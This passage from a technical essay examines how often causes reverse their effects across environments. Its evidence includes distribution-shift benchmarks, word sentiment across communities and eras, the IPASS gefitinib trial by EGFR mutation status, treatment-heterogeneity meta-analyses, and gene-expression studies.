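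An enlarged version of the survey, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last updated August 2025), covers eight datasets and 172 pairs. Changes in how the features relate to the label were still the most common kind of shift. Methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

None of this evidence shows that a cause reversed its effect. In the running example, a model trained where c is +1 has a risk of 2 in environments where x2 has no effect and 5 where it has the opposite effect. The survey's method would attribute the whole increase to a changed relation in both cases, so it would not distinguish a lost effect from a reversed one. The euro-dollar forecasts, the house-price study and the unstable causal inputs in Nastl and Hardt's tables have the same limitation.

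Liu and colleagues suspect that the tables leave out relevant variables, such as local economic conditions. In the move from California to Puerto Rico, the relation changed most for people with degrees who worked in business, management or education. A developer can use that finding to decide where to collect more data or look for a missing variable, but the study does not identify a recorded variable that explains the change.

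Reddy and colleagues also find a changed relation in all eight tables they examined, and attribute it to hidden causes that affect both the inputs and the label. Their estimates of its size cannot be right. They measure the information that the environment adds about the label once the inputs are known. For a yes-or-no label this is at most 1 bit, but seven of the eight estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13. The chain rule of information theory gives a second way to calculate the quantity, from the paper's other three measurements:

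changed relation = shift in inputs given the label + shift in label − shift in inputs.

This gives 0.02 for unemployment, 0.05 for food stamps, 0.10 for income and 0.42 for public health insurance. All eight values are still positive, but most are small. They also don't distinguish a hidden cause from a changed mechanism. Food stamps probably involve a changed mechanism, because US states have different eligibility rules. If so, the moderator is the state's rule, which anyone can look up.

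### Words

Language has clearer reversals, because readers judge how a reviewer felt directly from the words. An experimenter could check that "unpredictable" reverses its effect between car and film reviews by replacing it with "predictable" and asking readers how they think the reviewer felt. "Small" also reverses, since it is usually praise for a hearing aid and a complaint about a hotel room.

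*Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* (Hamilton, Clark and colleagues, 2016) estimates how often words reverse their sentiment. The researchers scored each word by how closely its use resembled that of words known to be positive or negative. Over 150 years of English, more than 5% of the words that express a sentiment switched between positive and negative. Sentiment also differed between communities on the discussion site Reddit. "Crazy" and "insane" were positive in a sports community and negative in one about women's perspectives, while "soft" was negative in the first and positive in the second. These scores measure how people use words, so they are less direct evidence than the experiment with readers would be.

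A recorded moderator explains most reversals, because websites store the product category or community and archives store the date. The subject is usually clear from the text too. Liu and colleagues make the same point more generally, that text and images usually contain most of the information needed for the label.

### Treatments

Lung cancer provides one of the best-documented reversals in medicine. In the IPASS trial, Mok, Wu and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 1,217 patients to the drug gefitinib or to chemotherapy. For 437 of these patients, they knew whether the tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene. The hazard ratio below compares the rate of disease progression or death on gefitinib with the rate on chemotherapy, so a value under 1 favours gefitinib.

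| Patients | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 | 0.65 to 0.85 |
| With the mutation (261) | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| Without the mutation (176) | 2.85 | 2.05 to 3.98 |

On a logarithmic scale, the Z values for the two groups are about −5.0 and 6.2, so T is 25 and the Gail–Simon p-value is below one in a million. A doctor who relied on the pooled result would have given gefitinib to everyone, including patients whose disease progressed much faster on it than on chemotherapy. The comparison was with chemotherapy, so the result does not mean that gefitinib is worse than no treatment for patients without the mutation. The mutation is the moderator, and a laboratory can test for it before treatment.

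Reversals this clear seem to be unusual. According to *Dealing with heterogeneity of treatment effects*, effects in opposite directions "may be uncommon", but differences in size are likely to be substantial. The most useful numbers come from *How often can meta-analyses of individual-level data individualize treatment?* (2018), which reviewed 327 meta-analyses that combined individual patients' records from several randomised trials. Of the 279 that compared subgroups, 102 (37%) reported at least one significant difference in the main outcome. Only 7 of the 187 such differences were large (at least 0.8 standard deviations).

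The review counts differences of any kind, so it gives no direct figure for reversals, but its results limit how common large ones could be. A treatment that helps one group by 0.4 standard deviations and harms another by 0.4 produces a difference of 0.8, so at most 7 of the 187 differences could be reversals of that size or larger. Smaller reversals could be more common. The original researchers recommended treating the groups differently for 42 of the differences, none of which was large.

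Some of the 187 are probably false positives. If each meta-analysis had made nine independent comparisons and no treatment effect had varied, 37% would still have reported at least one significant difference. Another review, *Age-treatment subgroup analyses in Cochrane intervention reviews*, is less prone to this problem because it looked only at age. It found significant differences in 11 of 65 analyses, when about three would be expected by chance. This suggests that age sometimes changes a treatment's effect, but the count does not distinguish changes in size from changes in direction.

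Single trials are a poor place to look for reversals. They usually have enough patients to measure the overall effect but too few to compare groups, as *Subgroup comparisons within and across studies in meta-analysis* (2025) points out. Many also compare groups badly. *High prevalence of potential biases threatens the interpretation of trials* reviewed trials in chronic disease and found that only 10 of the 43 with subgroup results reported a test for a difference between groups. None had stated the expected direction in advance.

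A trial of vitamin D in pregnancy, another example from the textbook chapter, illustrates the usual mistake of inferring that two effects differ because only one is significant. The supplement raised calcium levels significantly in bottle-fed babies (p = 0.0002) but not in breast-fed babies (p = 0.44). Compared directly, the two effects did not differ significantly (p = 0.22). The breast-fed group was smaller, and the estimated effects had the same sign.

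### Genes

Genetics offers many more causes to count. People inherit a random selection of their parents' gene variants, which makes a variant somewhat like a treatment in a randomised trial. Chen, Emmert-Streib and Storey (2007) used this randomness to work out which yeast genes regulate which others in *Harnessing naturally randomized transcription to infer regulatory relationships among genes*. In humans, researchers have measured how thousands of variants raise or lower the activity of particular genes and checked whether the direction is the same in other settings.

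*Expression Quantitative Trait Loci (eQTL) Mapping in Korean Patients With Crohn's Disease* compared blood samples from the Korean patients, from Japan, and from GTEx, a large database whose donors are mostly of European ancestry. Among genes with a significant effect in both groups being compared, the direction of the effect differed for 16 of 1,201 (1.3%) between the Korean and Japanese samples, 44 of 1,873 (2.3%) between the Japanese and GTEx samples, and 56 of 1,581 (3.5%) between the Korean and GTEx samples.

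Even these low rates may be too high. The variant that researchers measure is often a neighbour of the one that acts on the gene, and neighbouring variants occur in different combinations in different populations, so the measured variant's effect can appear to reverse when the causal variant's effect does not. This would fit the lower rate between the Korean and Japanese samples, which come from more closely related populations. No recorded moderator explains the individual reversals. The rates also leave out effects that were significant in only one set of samples, many of which may have become weaker without changing sign.

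Even when few causes reverse, a model that uses many causes can be likely to include one that does. If 3.5% of causes reverse between two environments, independently of one another, a model with 20 causes has a 51% chance of including at least one that reverses. On average, 0.7 of the 20 reverse, and if each cause has an effect of 1 and a variance of 1, this adds 2.8 to the model's risk. The 20 causes together explain a variance of 20, so the model remains useful, but it is wrong about any case in which a reversed cause matters most.

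Comparisons between tissues give similar figures. According to *Genetic and epigenetic regulation of gene expression*, which compared liver, muscle and two kinds of fat, about 40% to 50% of the effects in one tissue were also detectable in another, and fewer than 1% of these had opposite directions. Some reversals are real. *Insight into Genotype-Phenotype Associations through eQTL Mapping in Multiple Cell Types* found variants that raise the activity of the genes CD52 and CD101 in one type of immune cell and lower it in another, and confirmed this in a second group of patients. The moderator is cell type, which researchers record whenever they separate the cells. A mixed blood sample would show only the average effect.

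Researchers who switch genes off in experiments commonly assume that mechanisms stay fixed, according to *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025), which lists several such studies. The biological argument is that deleting one gene does not directly change how another gene responds to its own regulators.

In *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation*, Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues (2016) tested predictions based on this assumption using the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 undisturbed samples and 1,479 samples that each had one gene deleted. They applied invariant causal prediction to the undisturbed samples and four fifths of the deletions, then checked the predicted causes against the remaining fifth. They repeated this until they had tested against every deletion.

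A prediction passed if deleting the predicted cause pushed the expression of both genes outside the range seen in the other samples. About 0.1% of all possible pairs pass this test. Seven of the method's top 20 predictions passed, including the four most confident. On average, 25 random guesses would yield 0.03 successes. The second most confident prediction was that YPL273W affects YMR321C, the pair Peters and colleagues had used as an illustration.

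This is good evidence that some relationships carry over to experiments the method has not seen. It is weaker evidence about reversals because the method selects pairs whose relationship already looked stable in the training data, which makes genes with changing effects less likely to appear among its predictions. The standard for success also ignores direction. If the training data implied that a deletion would lower a gene's activity, and the activity instead rose to a record high, the prediction would still have counted as a success.
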